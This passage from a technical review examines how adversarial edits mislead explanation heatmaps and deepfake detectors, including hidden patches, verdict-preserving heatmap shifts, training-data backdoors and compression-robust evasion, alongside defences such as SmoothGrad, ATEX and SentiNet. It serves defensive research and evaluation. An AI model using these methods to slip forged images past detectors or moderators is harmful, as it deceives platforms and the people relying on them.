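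Image size probably matters as well. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient caused by an edit $\delta$ as $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a simple model with weights $w$ of fixed overall length, the worst $\delta$ changes the gradient in proportion to $\sum_i|w_i|$, which grows with the number of inputs. With evenly spread weights, the effect would be seven times as large for a 224-by-224 colour photograph as for a 32-by-32 one. Consistent with this, their small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack. The derivation explains only part of the result, because in such a simple model the edit multiplies every pixel's importance by the same factor, so the finished heatmap looks the same. An edit can change the pixels' relative importance only if the network combines its inputs in more than one way.

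Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network itself is fragile, not the heatmap method, since a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each of the two images. This is true in the example, where $(1,-1)$ is the true gradient at the new point. But the map gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, even though $x_2$ can never change $f$ by more than 0.02 in total. The slope in $x_2$ holds only over a tiny distance, so it is of little use to a moderator who wants to know what drove the verdict.

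### Working from queries alone

Someone who uploads a photograph to a marketplace normally cannot access the detector's gradients. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, 2022) ran a version of the targeted attack that needs only the classifier's output scores and the heatmap for each image submitted. Their program, AttaXAI, uses natural evolution strategies to minimise a loss much like the one above. Tsigos and colleagues used the same routine to test heatmaps.

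The tests covered four classifiers and five explanation methods, with 100 pairs of images for each combination and up to 50,000 queries per image. The labels stayed the same, and the heatmaps in the published examples closely resemble their targets. The plain gradient was the easiest map to copy onto another image. Guided backpropagation was the hardest on most of the networks but among the easiest on one, so these results are a poor basis for choosing a method.

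The average results are less striking than the examples. On ImageNet photographs and the VGG16 network, the mean squared error between the attacked map and its target ended at about $8\times10^{-10}$. If the values in each map sum to 1, as they do in Dombrowski and colleagues' work, the average pixel value in a 224-by-224 map is about $2\times10^{-5}$. The error is then about twice the square of that value, $4\times10^{-10}$, so the typical attacked map may have been only a rough copy of its target. Raising the number of queries from 10,000 to 50,000 cut the error in the map by about a third but more than tripled the measured change to the image.

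At one upload a second, 50,000 queries would take about 14 hours, and a marketplace would probably notice. AttaXAI needs heatmaps as well as scores, so a platform can also hinder it by showing heatmaps only to its own moderators. An outsider could rebuild a RISE or occlusion map from the scores, but each map would take many queries. Tamam and colleagues did not test RISE, occlusion, Grad-CAM or any forensic detector.

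### X-Shift and the heatmaps of CLIP

CLIP is a public model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, so software can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. It splits the image into patches, and a heatmap can show how closely each patch matches a label such as "bench". *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) presents an attack on these maps called X-Shift. The attacker picks an unrelated target phrase, such as "ground", and adjusts the image so that certain patches match that phrase better, while CLIP still labels the whole picture "bench".

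The main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{xai}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in\text{Top}K}s_i+\frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin\text{Top}K}s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the match between patch $i$ and the target phrase and $P$ is the number of patches. Minimising it raises the match in the $K$ best patches and lowers it elsewhere. A second term penalises any drift from the original label for the image as a whole. A third penalises patches that match some other label better than the target, and a fourth is supposed to concentrate the heat in a few patches. As printed, the fourth term would spread the heat out instead, so the formula or its description contains a sign error. The program also limits how many pixels may change.

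Babadi and Karimipour measure the attack's success by the overlap between the sets of hottest patches before and after it. The overlap is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so an overlap of 1 means that no patch left the top group. The columns are three versions of CLIP.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
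| MS-COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |

Overlap understates how much of the map survives. In the strongest result, an overlap of 0.450, roughly 62% of the hottest patches were still among the hottest afterwards. The effect is weak on Flickr30k, where between 84% and 93% remained. Any kind of noise might cause some of this movement, and there is no random-noise baseline to rule that out. The overlap is also measured on the map for the target phrase, whereas a reviewer would normally see the map for the predicted label.

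The paper also leaves some doubt about how reliably the verdict survived. It cites changes in probability of at most 0.004 on any dataset as evidence that the label held. But such small shifts are weak evidence, because in the paper's comparison on COCO photographs, ordinary attacks that did change the label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. That comparison also recorded label changes directly, and X-Shift caused none. The ordinary attacks moved the heatmaps further than X-Shift did, but they were allowed to alter the pixels 32 times as much.

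Attacks designed on one version of CLIP partly carried over to the others. Those designed on ViT-B/32 gave an overlap of 0.588 on ViT-B/16 and 0.632 on ViT-L/14, compared with 0.575 on ViT-B/32 itself. Those designed on ViT-L/14 transferred poorly, with overlaps of 0.782 and 0.857. Transfer would help an attacker who knows that a platform uses CLIP but not which version. The missing noise baseline matters most for these transfer results, because the remaining effects are small.

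Babadi and Karimipour also tested the attack with parts of the loss removed. They write that the map barely moves without the term meant to move it, but their table contradicts this. That version has the lowest overlap, 0.724 compared with 0.786 for the full attack, which means the map moved most without the term.

X-Shift is described as a "grey-box" attack that needs no access to the model's parameters. However, it follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and computing that gradient normally requires a copy of the model. The usual classification would treat this as close to white-box access. Anyone can download CLIP, but a detector that a company keeps private is much harder to obtain.

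### A test on deepfake detectors for sound

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, apply the attack to forensic classifiers for audio rather than images. They randomly selected 100 recordings from SONICS, a collection of real and AI-generated songs, and attacked three detectors. VGGish is a convolutional network that detects local patterns in a spectrogram, a picture of a sound's frequencies over time. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) and SpecTTTra use attention, which lets distant parts of the recording influence each other. They produced the heatmaps with Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

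They compared three attacks. The first, a standard PGD attack, only makes the heatmap as different as possible. The second adapts X-Shift to push heat into a chosen, irrelevant part of the spectrogram. Their own attack tries to hide the noise under the music:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{explain}}+\lambda_{\text{aud}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,20\log_{10}|\mathcal{F}(\delta)|-T(x))^2\big]+\lambda_{\text{pred}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} .$$

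The first term is the similarity between the old and new heatmaps. The second penalises the added noise only where its spectrum, $\mathcal{F}(\delta)$, exceeds $T(x)$, the level below which the recording should drown out the noise. The last term penalises a change of verdict.

For each attack, the table gives the median audio quality afterwards on six automatic measures, with the range of each in brackets. Higher is better on all six measures.

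| Detector | Attack | PEAQ (−4 to 0) | PESQ (−0.5 to 4.5) | ViSQOL (1 to 5) | CDPAM (0 to 1) | STOI (0 to 1) | Zimtohrli (0 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AST | Masked noise | −2.00 | 4.06 | 4.64 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 4.42 |
| AST | PGD | −3.39 | 2.77 | 3.80 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 3.10 |
| AST | X-Shift | −1.80 | 3.87 | 4.46 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 3.47 |
| SpecTTTra | Masked noise | −2.55 | 3.77 | 4.15 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 3.79 |
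| SpecTTTra | PGD | −3.39 | 2.76 | 3.79 | 0.859 | 0.950 | 3.14 |
| SpecTTTra | X-Shift | −2.10 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 0.925 | 0.993 | 3.70 |
| VGGish | Masked noise | −0.41 | 4.43 | 4.89 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 4.62 |
| VGGish | PGD | −3.37 | 2.84 | 3.86 | 0.842 | 0.953 | 3.22 |
| VGGish | X-Shift | −2.16 | 3.78 | 4.31 | 0.938 | 0.990 | 3.56 |

PGD damages the sound badly. Masked noise does best on every measure for VGGish, but X-Shift beats it on three of the six for SpecTTTra. Kitłowski and colleagues call their changes inaudible, though no human listeners took part. That description fits the VGGish result better than the results for AST and SpecTTTra. In the international standard that PEAQ comes from, −1 means audible but not annoying and −2 means slightly annoying. Masked noise scores −2.00 on AST and −2.55 on SpecTTTra.

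To compare the detectors, they give each attacked recording a score of

$$\Big(1-\frac{C+T}{2}\Big)\times\mathbf{1}[\text{same verdict}]\times Q ,$$

where $C$ is the similarity of the two heatmaps, $T$ is the overlap of their hottest parts and $Q$ is the audio quality on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that changes the verdict scores zero. They then rank the nine combinations of detector and attack, with low ranks for the most vulnerable. SpecTTTra resisted best, with a mean rank of 7.83. VGGish averaged 4.17 and AST was the weakest at 3.00.

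The paper reports ranks without raw figures, so it shows which detectors' heatmaps were easier to move but not how far they moved. SpecTTTra ranked best, but its heatmaps may still have shifted a good deal. Part of its lead could also come from the quality factor, because masked noise degraded recordings more on SpecTTTra than on the other detectors. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that attention-based models are easier to steer than convolutional ones. The AST results support this, but SpecTTTra also uses attention and was the most resistant.

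Dense rock and electronic tracks were easy to attack, probably because they can hide more noise, while classical and acoustic pieces with frequent silences were hard.

Nobody seems to have published the same test for detectors of forged images. The closest experiments change the verdict as well as the heatmap. *2D-Malafide* (2024) applies a small filter that hides the artefacts face-forgery detectors look for in the middle of the face, and the average Grad-CAM maps change along with the score. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024), the attacker corrupts the training data so that a chosen facial feature switches the verdict. Grad-CAM then highlights the mouth or the whole face, so the heatmap looks normal, whereas with an older kind of backdoor it highlighted a corner of the picture.

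Image detectors are probably vulnerable too. Many use the same kinds of network as the classifiers in the earlier attacks, and the curvature argument does not depend on what the classes mean. Keeping a "fake" verdict may even be easier, because added noise is itself a form of editing and could raise the "fake" score. But the noise would have to survive the compression that platforms apply to uploads.

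### Altering the detector instead of the image

Someone who controls the detector can make every heatmap misleading without editing any images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. The developer retrains the model slightly so that race no longer appears in the explanations, though the model still relies on it, and then submits it to a regulator. A company selling a forgery detector that relies on an irrelevant cue could similarly retrain it so that its heatmaps highlight faces.

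The retraining adds a heatmap penalty to the usual classification loss. One version penalises any difference between the heatmap and a fixed pattern, such as a frame around the edge of the picture. Heo and colleagues applied this to three standard ImageNet networks and checked 10,000 photographs outside the training set. Grad-CAM maps came close enough to the pattern, by their own threshold, in 89.2%, 97.3% and 81.8% of cases. They report that accuracy fell by around two percentage points across all their manipulations, and the largest drop in their results is 3.1 points. A more ambitious version, meant to swap the heatmaps for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture, worked on some networks and failed almost completely on another.

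*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If real images occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values, a developer can keep the network's outputs on that surface unchanged while altering its slopes in directions that leave the surface. Those slopes affect a gradient heatmap but not accuracy on real images.

Heo and colleagues tested on one network whether retraining had made it use different regions, in which case its new heatmaps would be faithful. They disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured how much the predictions worsened. When they followed the original network's heatmaps, the predictions of both networks worsened by almost the same amount, so the retrained network still relied on the old regions. When they followed the retrained network's own heatmaps, its predictions worsened less than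 when they disturbed pixels in random order. The new heatmaps were therefore unfaithful, which is a stronger claim than Ghorbani and colleagues make about attacks on images.

The same test offers some protection to regulators and to platforms buying a detector. They could disturb pixels in the order the detector's heatmaps suggest and compare the result with that of disturbing pixels in random order. A heatmap that does worse than random deserves suspicion, whatever the reason. Heo and colleagues say that a regulator cannot uncover the hidden bias without the original model or its training data, but this test requires neither.

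### Making heatmaps harder to move

The curvature bound shrinks as $\beta$ decreases, so Dombrowski and colleagues defend the heatmap by computing it on a copy of the network in which softplus neurons with a small $\beta$, around 1, replace the ReLU neurons. The detector does not change, and the map still takes only one forward and one backward pass. This defence recovered the original heatmaps from attacked images for the methods they tried.

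They also tested the smoothing against an attacker who knows about it and optimises against the smoothed map. Over 100 targeted attacks, the smoothed maps resembled the attacker's target less than unsmoothed maps did, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more so. The result is encouraging, but it covers ordinary photographs and shows only that the attack becomes harder. Smoothing also makes the heatmap less faithful, since it now explains a smoothed version of the network that produced the verdict.

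SmoothGrad gets a similar effect by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their heatmaps. In the two-input example, averaging over noise in $x_2$ with a standard deviation of 0.02 multiplies the second part of the gradient by $e^{-2}$, about 0.14. The attacker's move turns $(1,\,0.14)$ into $(1,\,-0.14)$, and a moderator would correctly conclude at either point that $x_2$ hardly matters. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging and softplus smoothing are equivalent for a single-layer network. On deeper networks, they find the two about equally robust, again against an attacker who targets the defence. SmoothGrad is slower because it needs a pass for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

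SmoothGrad also makes it harder to tamper with the detector without reducing its accuracy. When Heo and colleagues tried to retrain a network to produce convincingly wrong SmoothGrad maps, its top-5 accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, which a buyer would probably notice.

Averaging or comparing different explanation methods might help too, if an attack on one doesn't affect the others. Heo and colleagues' results are mixed. Networks retrained to move Grad-CAM's heat to the edge of the picture fooled LRP at rates of only 0.4% to 5.8%, but networks retrained against LRP also fooled the plain gradient at rates of 67% to 88%. Each of these attacks targeted only one method. An attacker who knew which methods were in use could add a penalty for each, and it is unclear how much harder that would make the attack. Running several methods also takes more computing time, and their maps often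 disagree even without an attack.

A different approach trains the network to produce stable heatmaps. In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue that softplus alone cannot be enough, because earlier attackers had already switched to it and still succeeded. Their measurements make a better case than this argument, which is weak because those attackers used a steep softplus to imitate ReLU during the search, while the defence uses a gentle one.

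ATEX creates extra training points by stepping from each image at right angles to its gradient, then trains the network to give the same output there. If the output stays constant in all of those directions, the gradient's direction can change only a little. This avoids second derivatives, which would add a lot of computation to training. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, the strongest untargeted attack left 70.2% of the most important pixels in place with ATEX and 48.4% with softplus alone. The rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after the attack was 0.686 with ATEX and 0.536 without.

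ATEX requires an extra round of training and slightly lowers accuracy. Fashion-MNIST accuracy was 88.4% when Tang and colleagues trained for the weakest attack and 87.0% for the strongest. The attacks appear to use the defended network's own gradients, which is roughly what an informed attacker would do. But the method offers no formal guarantee, and the tests cover only 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing and handwritten digits. Forgery detectors rely on faint traces in much larger images, and a network trained to ignore small changes might miss some of them.

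Ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its verdict on attacked images, also makes its heatmaps cleaner. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why the gradients of such networks concentrate on few pixels. A cleaner map is easier to read but can still be false. Heo and colleagues retrained an adversarially trained network so that its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted the wrong parts of the image, and the network still resisted ordinary attacks.

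The strongest protection would be a certified bound, which is a proof that, for a particular image, no change below a stated size can push more than a stated share of the hottest pixels out of the map. The curvature theorem has the right form, but $C$ depends on the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, which is usually enormous in a deep network. So the theorem supports the claim that a smaller $\beta$ helps, but it would rarely give a moderator a useful limit for one photograph. A certificate would also guarantee only stability. A program that highlighted the centre of every photograph would pass, because no edit could change its map.

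## Changing the verdict with an edit the heatmap does not show

If an attacker leaves the verdict at "fake", a moderator has to overrule it for the attack to succeed. A more direct attack changes the verdict to "authentic" with an edit that the heatmap does not highlight. Subramanya and colleagues tested whether this is possible under conditions that leave little doubt about what caused the error.

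### The patch experiment

The attack can change only a square patch in the corner of a photograph, covering 8.2% of the image. Pixels inside the patch can have any value, so a person can see it. Ordinary patches like this also fool image classifiers. In one example, a patch makes a network label a French bulldog "soccer ball", but the Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball" lights up over the patch and exposes it.

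To keep the patch off the map, Subramanya and colleagues add a second term to the attacker's objective. Let $x_0$ be the photograph, $z$ the patch, and $m$ a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The edited image is $\tilde x = x_0\odot(1-m)+z\odot m$, and the attack looks for the patch that minimises

$$\ell(\tilde x;t)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\hat G^t_{ij}(\tilde x)\,m_{ij}.$$

The first term is small when the network gives a high probability to the attacker's chosen label $t$. $\hat G^t$ is the Grad-CAM map for that label, scaled so that its values sum to 1. The second term is therefore the share of the map's total that falls inside the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to hiding the patch relative to fooling the network.

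Subramanya and colleagues call this share the energy ratio. It is 0 if none of the heat falls in the patch and 1 if all of it does. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 0.082, because the patch covers 8.2% of the area.

The table compares ordinary patches with patches optimised not to appear on the heatmap. A targeted attack counts as successful if the network returns the attacker's chosen label, and the untargeted attack counts as successful if the label changes at all.

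| Network | Attack | Heat inside the patch | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | Targeted | 76.3% → 6.8% | 99.98% → 77.9% |
| VGG19 | Untargeted | 50.9% → 2.6% | 99.94% → 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | Targeted | 61.9% → 8.2% | 100% → 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Targeted | 71.3% → 5.3% | 99.9% → 93.6% |
| GAIN | Targeted | 37.9% → 3.2% | 94.3% → 94.7% |

On VGG19, hiding the patch lowered the targeted attack's success rate by about 22 percentage points. Only about 3% of the photographs kept their original label, though, and the other failures received a third label, which was also wrong. A forgery detector usually has just two labels, so any change from "fake" gives the forger the result they want.

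GAIN is a version of VGG19 trained with object outlines to produce better Grad-CAM maps. The extra training did not protect it from the attack, which hid the patch without any drop in success rate.

A patch hidden from the heatmap can leave a noticeably cold square in the corner, so Subramanya and colleagues made a version that also draws heat to the opposite corner. This version produced the chosen label in 83.5% of cases, and 15.0% of the heat fell inside the patch, compared with 77.0% for an ordinary patch. The patch was still warmer than average but no longer stood out.

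They also checked whether the hidden patches showed up on occlusion maps, which the attack had not targeted. On GAIN, the energy ratio fell from 80.4% to 31.6%. The paper counts this as hidden, but 31.6% is nearly four times the patch's share of the area, so a moderator with an occlusion map might well notice the patch. An attacker who optimised against occlusion directly might hide it better.

A single patch can also work on many photographs. For each of 20 categories, Subramanya and colleagues optimised one patch on one set of images and tested it on another. Seventeen of the patches succeeded more than 90% of the time, and none contained more than 3.7% of the heat. The worst, for "cow", worked on only 34.3% of images. The ordinary patches for "bus" and "plant" were also almost invisible on the map, although they were not optimised to be.

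### Why the patch counts against the heatmap

When an attack changes the heatmap but not the verdict, someone defending the heatmap can argue that it reflects new evidence elsewhere in the edited image. Here only the patch changed, so a heatmap for the wrong label that leaves out the patch does not show what caused the error.

A patch might still work by combining with something already in the picture, such as the bulldog's round head, and some heat on the head would then be justified. But the reusable patches worked on photographs with very different contents, so they cannot have depended much on what was in any one photograph. Even a patch that needed the dog's head should get more heat than an average piece of background.

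Part of the explanation probably lies in Grad-CAM's averaging step. VGG19's later layers can weight the same channel differently at each place in the grid, but Grad-CAM replaces those separate gradients with their mean. Suppose the patch covers the top-left cell, and one channel has these gradients and activations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-1\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

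To a first approximation, the patch adds $4\times3=12$ to the logit through this channel. But the four gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight and the map stays blank.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-34 averages each channel over the grid before classifying. All the gradients in a channel are therefore equal, and taking their mean loses no information. In ResNet-34, the fault more likely comes from stretching the grid over the photograph, which is accurate only if each cell's activation comes from the pixels beneath it. In a deep network, a cell can respond to pixels across most of the image, so a corner patch can activate cells near the middle and make heat appear over pixels that nobody edited.

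All of these networks classify everyday objects. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a forgery detector or a moderation classifier, so the figures indicate Grad-CAM's weaknesses but don't measure any platform's risk. A forger may have an easier task in one respect if the platform always displays the Grad-CAM map for "fake". That map omits negative evidence, so a patch that pushes the detector towards "authentic" would tend to disappear from it even without a hiding term.

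### Whether a defender can still find the edit

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) are more optimistic about using Grad-CAM to catch patches. Their program, *SentiNet*, cuts out the region Grad-CAM highlights in a suspect image, pastes it onto clean test images, and counts how many of them the classifier then gives the suspect image's label. It repeats the test with noise in the same shape, because a large region can cause errors by covering the main object. If the region fools the classifier on many images with its original content but not with noise, it is probably a patch. On average, SentiNet caught 96.2% of attacked images and passed 95.4% of clean ones.

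Chou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how SentiNet works, and report that a patch with little enough heat to escape detection no longer fools the classifier on most images. Subramanya and colleagues' results with reusable patches conflict with this, at least for GAIN and its 20 categories. The disagreement matters less to a forger with a single photograph of a vase, whose patch only has to work on that photograph. Such a patch would probably pass SentiNet's pasting test.

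An attacker who spreads faint noise over the whole image may not need to do anything extra to keep the heatmap looking the same. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an ImageNet classifier with three standard methods, none of which tries to control the heatmap. For every existing explanation method they tried, the maps of the clean and attacked images looked the same to the eye, though the classifier gave the images different labels. They could tell clean images from attacked ones by subtracting the map for one class from the map for another, but they assume the attacker does not know about this test.

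Subramanya and colleagues found roughly the same. After a standard whole-image attack, the Grad-CAM map for the original label still had a 77% overlap with the map from before the attack. When the attack was also optimised against the map, the overlap fell to 64%. A trained classifier can detect differences that people miss, as Pinhasov and colleagues' alarm did, but a moderator looking at the map would see little sign of the attack.

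### Small and spread-out edits against forensic detectors

Tiny edits can change a forensic detector's verdict, but the studies that show this usually don't check the heatmap. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that had recognised images from nearly a dozen generators it was not trained on. They optimised one visible patch covering 1% of the image and pasted it onto 10,000 other fakes. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.966 to 0.085, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

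Changing a scattered 1% of the pixels by a single brightness level was also enough to get half of the fakes past the detector, and changing 4% got 89.7% past it. Making half of the genuine photographs look fake required changing just under 7% of the pixels. A person could not see such edits, and a coarse heatmap would have no single region to mark.

Carlini and Farid also altered an input to the image generator instead of the finished picture, so there was no edited region for a heatmap to highlight. One fixed change reduced the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.17, and the new faces looked just as realistic.

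Their black-box attack did not query the target detector. They trained their own detector, attacked it, and submitted the resulting images to the target. Their detector was clearly worse than the target, with an AUROC of 0.85, yet the attack reduced the target's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.22. Keeping a detector secret therefore gives a platform only limited protection.

Carlini and Farid found that the changes needed to fool a forensic detector are about ten times smaller than those needed to fool an ImageNet classifier. A patch aimed at a forensic detector might therefore have more room left to control the heatmap, but they did not measure heatmaps.

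*2D-Malafide* examined both the verdict and the heatmap. The attack applies a filter that replaces every pixel with a weighted mix of its neighbours, using the same weights across the whole image and for every fake of a given kind. Against CADDM, a face-forgery detector, filters 27 pixels wide raised the equal error rate from at most 2.5% to between 46% and 52%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes and rejects genuine faces at the same rate, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

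Filters optimised on CADDM transferred poorly to a second detector, SBI. At the same width, SBI's error rate was at most about 8%, compared with up to 7.1% without a filter. Larger filters also distorted some faces beyond recognition, which a moderator would notice at once.

The heatmaps changed even with the smallest filter, 3 pixels wide. On unfiltered DeepFakes frames, CADDM's average "fake" map centred on the eyes and eyebrows, where the software often leaves visible flaws such as double eyebrows. After filtering, that heat was gone, and the "authentic" map resembled the one for genuine faces. The paper says this is why the filter misleads the detector. But the equal error rate for this filter was only 3.2%, so CADDM's scores still separated nearly all the filtered fakes from genuine faces, even though the heatmaps had changed.

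### Editing where the heatmap is cold

An attacker can also use the heatmap to decide where to edit. In *Explainability-driven adversarial robustness assessment for generalized deepfake detectors*, Cirillo, Gervasio and Amerini (2025) compute a heatmap for the detector's verdict and add adversarial noise to the regions ranked most and least relevant. They then measure the fall in accuracy and the attack success rate. They conclude that the method exposes weaknesses even in detectors that generalise well.

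*Deepfake Detection, Attribution, and Authentication*, by Amerini, Barni and colleagues, gives average results for this work. The attacks succeeded 50.1% of the time on images from ProGAN, an older generator, where the detectors' accuracy was 99.7%. The success rate was higher on images from DALL-E 3 (73.7%) and Midjourney (75.6%), but the detectors' accuracy on those images was only 51.2% and 50.0%. That is about what guessing would achieve if half the images are real, so a heatmap would explain a nearly worthless verdict. The averages also combine the two kinds of region, so they do not show how well the attacks work where the map is cold.

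Success in a cold region would not by itself prove that the heatmap was wrong. Suppose the "fake" logit is

$$c-4\max(0,\,w-0.1),$$

where $c=3$ measures the crack in the vase and $w=0$ measures a pattern on the wall. A tiny change to $w$ has no effect, and neither does covering the wall, so gradient and occlusion maps both correctly leave the wall blank. If the attacker raises $w$ to 0.9, the logit falls to −0.2 and the verdict becomes "authentic". The original map was accurate about the original photograph, but an attacker could still make the score depend on the wall.

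A new map computed after the edit should mark the wall, because covering the wall would now restore the "fake" verdict. The patch experiment checks this second map, so it tests faithfulness better than the success rate of edits placed using the first map. From either result, a moderator can conclude that a blank area is not necessarily safe to ignore. Comparisons of hot and cold regions should also use equal areas and equally strong noise, since most of an image is often cold.

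Tsigos and colleagues attacked only the segments that each method ranked highest, but their results give indirect evidence about other segments. On Face2Face frames, the detector's accuracy was still 73.7% after they added noise to the top three segments chosen by Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, but only 48.4% after they added it to LIME's top three. The two methods must often have chosen different segments, so some of the most effective places to attack were outside Grad-CAM++'s top three. Those places may still have scored fairly high on its heatmap, so this is weaker evidence than an attack on the lowest-scoring regions would be.

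### After the image goes online

Platforms usually recompress and resize uploads, which can destroy a faint edit. Experiments on this have measured the effect on the verdict but not on the heatmap, so an edit might still change the verdict after this processing but become visible on the heatmap.

Saving an image to a file can undo an attack. Carlini and Farid's first attack made changes so small that they were rounded away when the image was saved as a PNG, which stores only whole brightness levels. When they restricted the changes to whole levels, the detector still misclassified the images after they were saved as PNG or even JPEG.

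Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, found that attacks stay effective after the kinds of processing that social networks apply. The benchmark *RAID* (2025) measured how much JPEG compression weakens attacks. At JPEG quality 75, attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels succeeded 55.6% to 83.2% of the time on convolutional detectors. On detectors built on CLIP, compression lowered the success rate from 86.5%–97.6% to 45.2%–67.2%. Doubling the permitted noise raised success rates after compression to 59.0%–93.1%.

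Heavier compression does more damage to added noise. *TIGA* (2026) reports that at JPEG quality 30, only 29.4% of images attacked with PGD and 2.4% of those attacked with SimBA, a query-based method, still passed as real. The paper's own attack acts while the generator makes the picture, so the misleading signal is part of the content. Even at quality 10, 97.3% of its images passed.

Compression can also weaken the detector. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) studies detectors that judge an image by how well a generator can rebuild it. Light compression at quality 90 made the attacks slightly less effective, but stronger compression harmed detection more than it helped against the attacks.

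In control tests without an attack, *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) found that JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the share of fakes that one detector caught from 93.5% to 0.48%, while blurring raised it to 98.7%. Almost any attack would seem to survive compression on that detector. An attack's success rate after upload therefore means little without a figure for unattacked fakes that went through the same processing.

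Resizing offered little protection in the same tests. When attackers had a copy of the target detector and used either of two existing attacks, detectors caught less than 3% of fakes on average after the images were halved or doubled in size. With the paper's own method, they caught an average of 24.7% after halving and 13.9% after doubling.

A forger may therefore be able to change the verdict just by uploading the image. Amerini and colleagues describe TrueFake, a collection of 600,000 real and generated images that researchers shared on social networks. The images still looked good, but compression smoothed away the faint traces that detectors use, and accuracy fell sharply. Retraining the detectors on shared images restored their accuracy.

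An attacker can also prepare for a particular platform. *RAID* notes that attackers can account for compression and similar changes when optimising an attack, though the attack would then probably transfer less well to other detectors. For video, Amerini and colleagues describe an emulator that reproduces a platform's compression after fewer than 50 test uploads. It is meant for training better detectors, but a forger could use the same technique to test an attack in advance.

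There is less evidence about moderation systems, and some of it concerns edits that trigger moderation instead of evading it. *MIRAGE* (2026) alters personal photographs so that the moderation in a commercial AI image editor blocks attempts to manipulate them. In tests on 48 images, the protection survived most ordinary processing, including JPEG compression and simulated screenshots. The lowest protection rate was 72%, for OpenAI's GPT-Image after a square crop like those in social-media previews. When an adversary tried to remove the alterations, the lowest rate was 65%, for Google's Gemini, after adjusting for the quality of the edits that got through.

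## Detectors that respond to something other than the edited region

The attacks described so far add something to an image, such as noise, a patch or a filter. A forger can also get past a detector by removing a trace that the editing tool left in the rest of the photograph, if the detector relies on that trace. On this view, the detector is the weak point. When its evidence that an image is fake is spread evenly across the frame, a heatmap that represents the detector faithfully cannot single out the edit.

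In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) argue in detail that detectors respond to global artifacts rather than to the generated content. Their test, Inpainting Exchange, takes an inpainted photograph and restores the original pixels everywhere outside the edit. The generated content stays the same, so a detector that had recognised it should still flag the picture. Most detectors that had worked well on the inpainted photographs missed the restored versions.

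### How inpainting changes pixels outside the edit

Most current inpainting tools use latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the photograph. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns the photograph $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers. A diffusion model $G$ generates new content in the part of the grid that corresponds to the mask $M$, the region the user has selected. A decoder $\mathcal{D}$ then turns the whole grid back into pixels:

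$$\tilde{x}=\mathcal{D}\big(G(\mathcal{E}(x),M)\big).$$

Even if the diffusion model does not change the compressed representation outside the mask, the decoder still reconstructs the pixels there from that representation.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the grid has four numbers for each 8-by-8 block of pixels, which contains 192 colour values. An autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) that learns to keep its squared error low will use those numbers for shapes and recurring textures. It mostly loses sensor noise, the random speckle that a camera adds, because the noise in one pixel doesn't help predict the noise in the next.

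Nebioglu and colleagues treat the photograph as a meaningful signal plus noise, $x=s+n$. Given the compressed version $z$, the guess with the lowest squared error is the average of all the photographs that $z$ could represent. The variance of the original then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid z)\big].$$

The reconstruction keeps only the first part. If $z$ contains no information about the noise, all of the noise is in the second part. Suppose a plain wall has a true brightness of 120 and the noise has a variance of 9. The camera may record 117, 122 and 119 in neighbouring pixels, but the decoder returns about 120 for all three.

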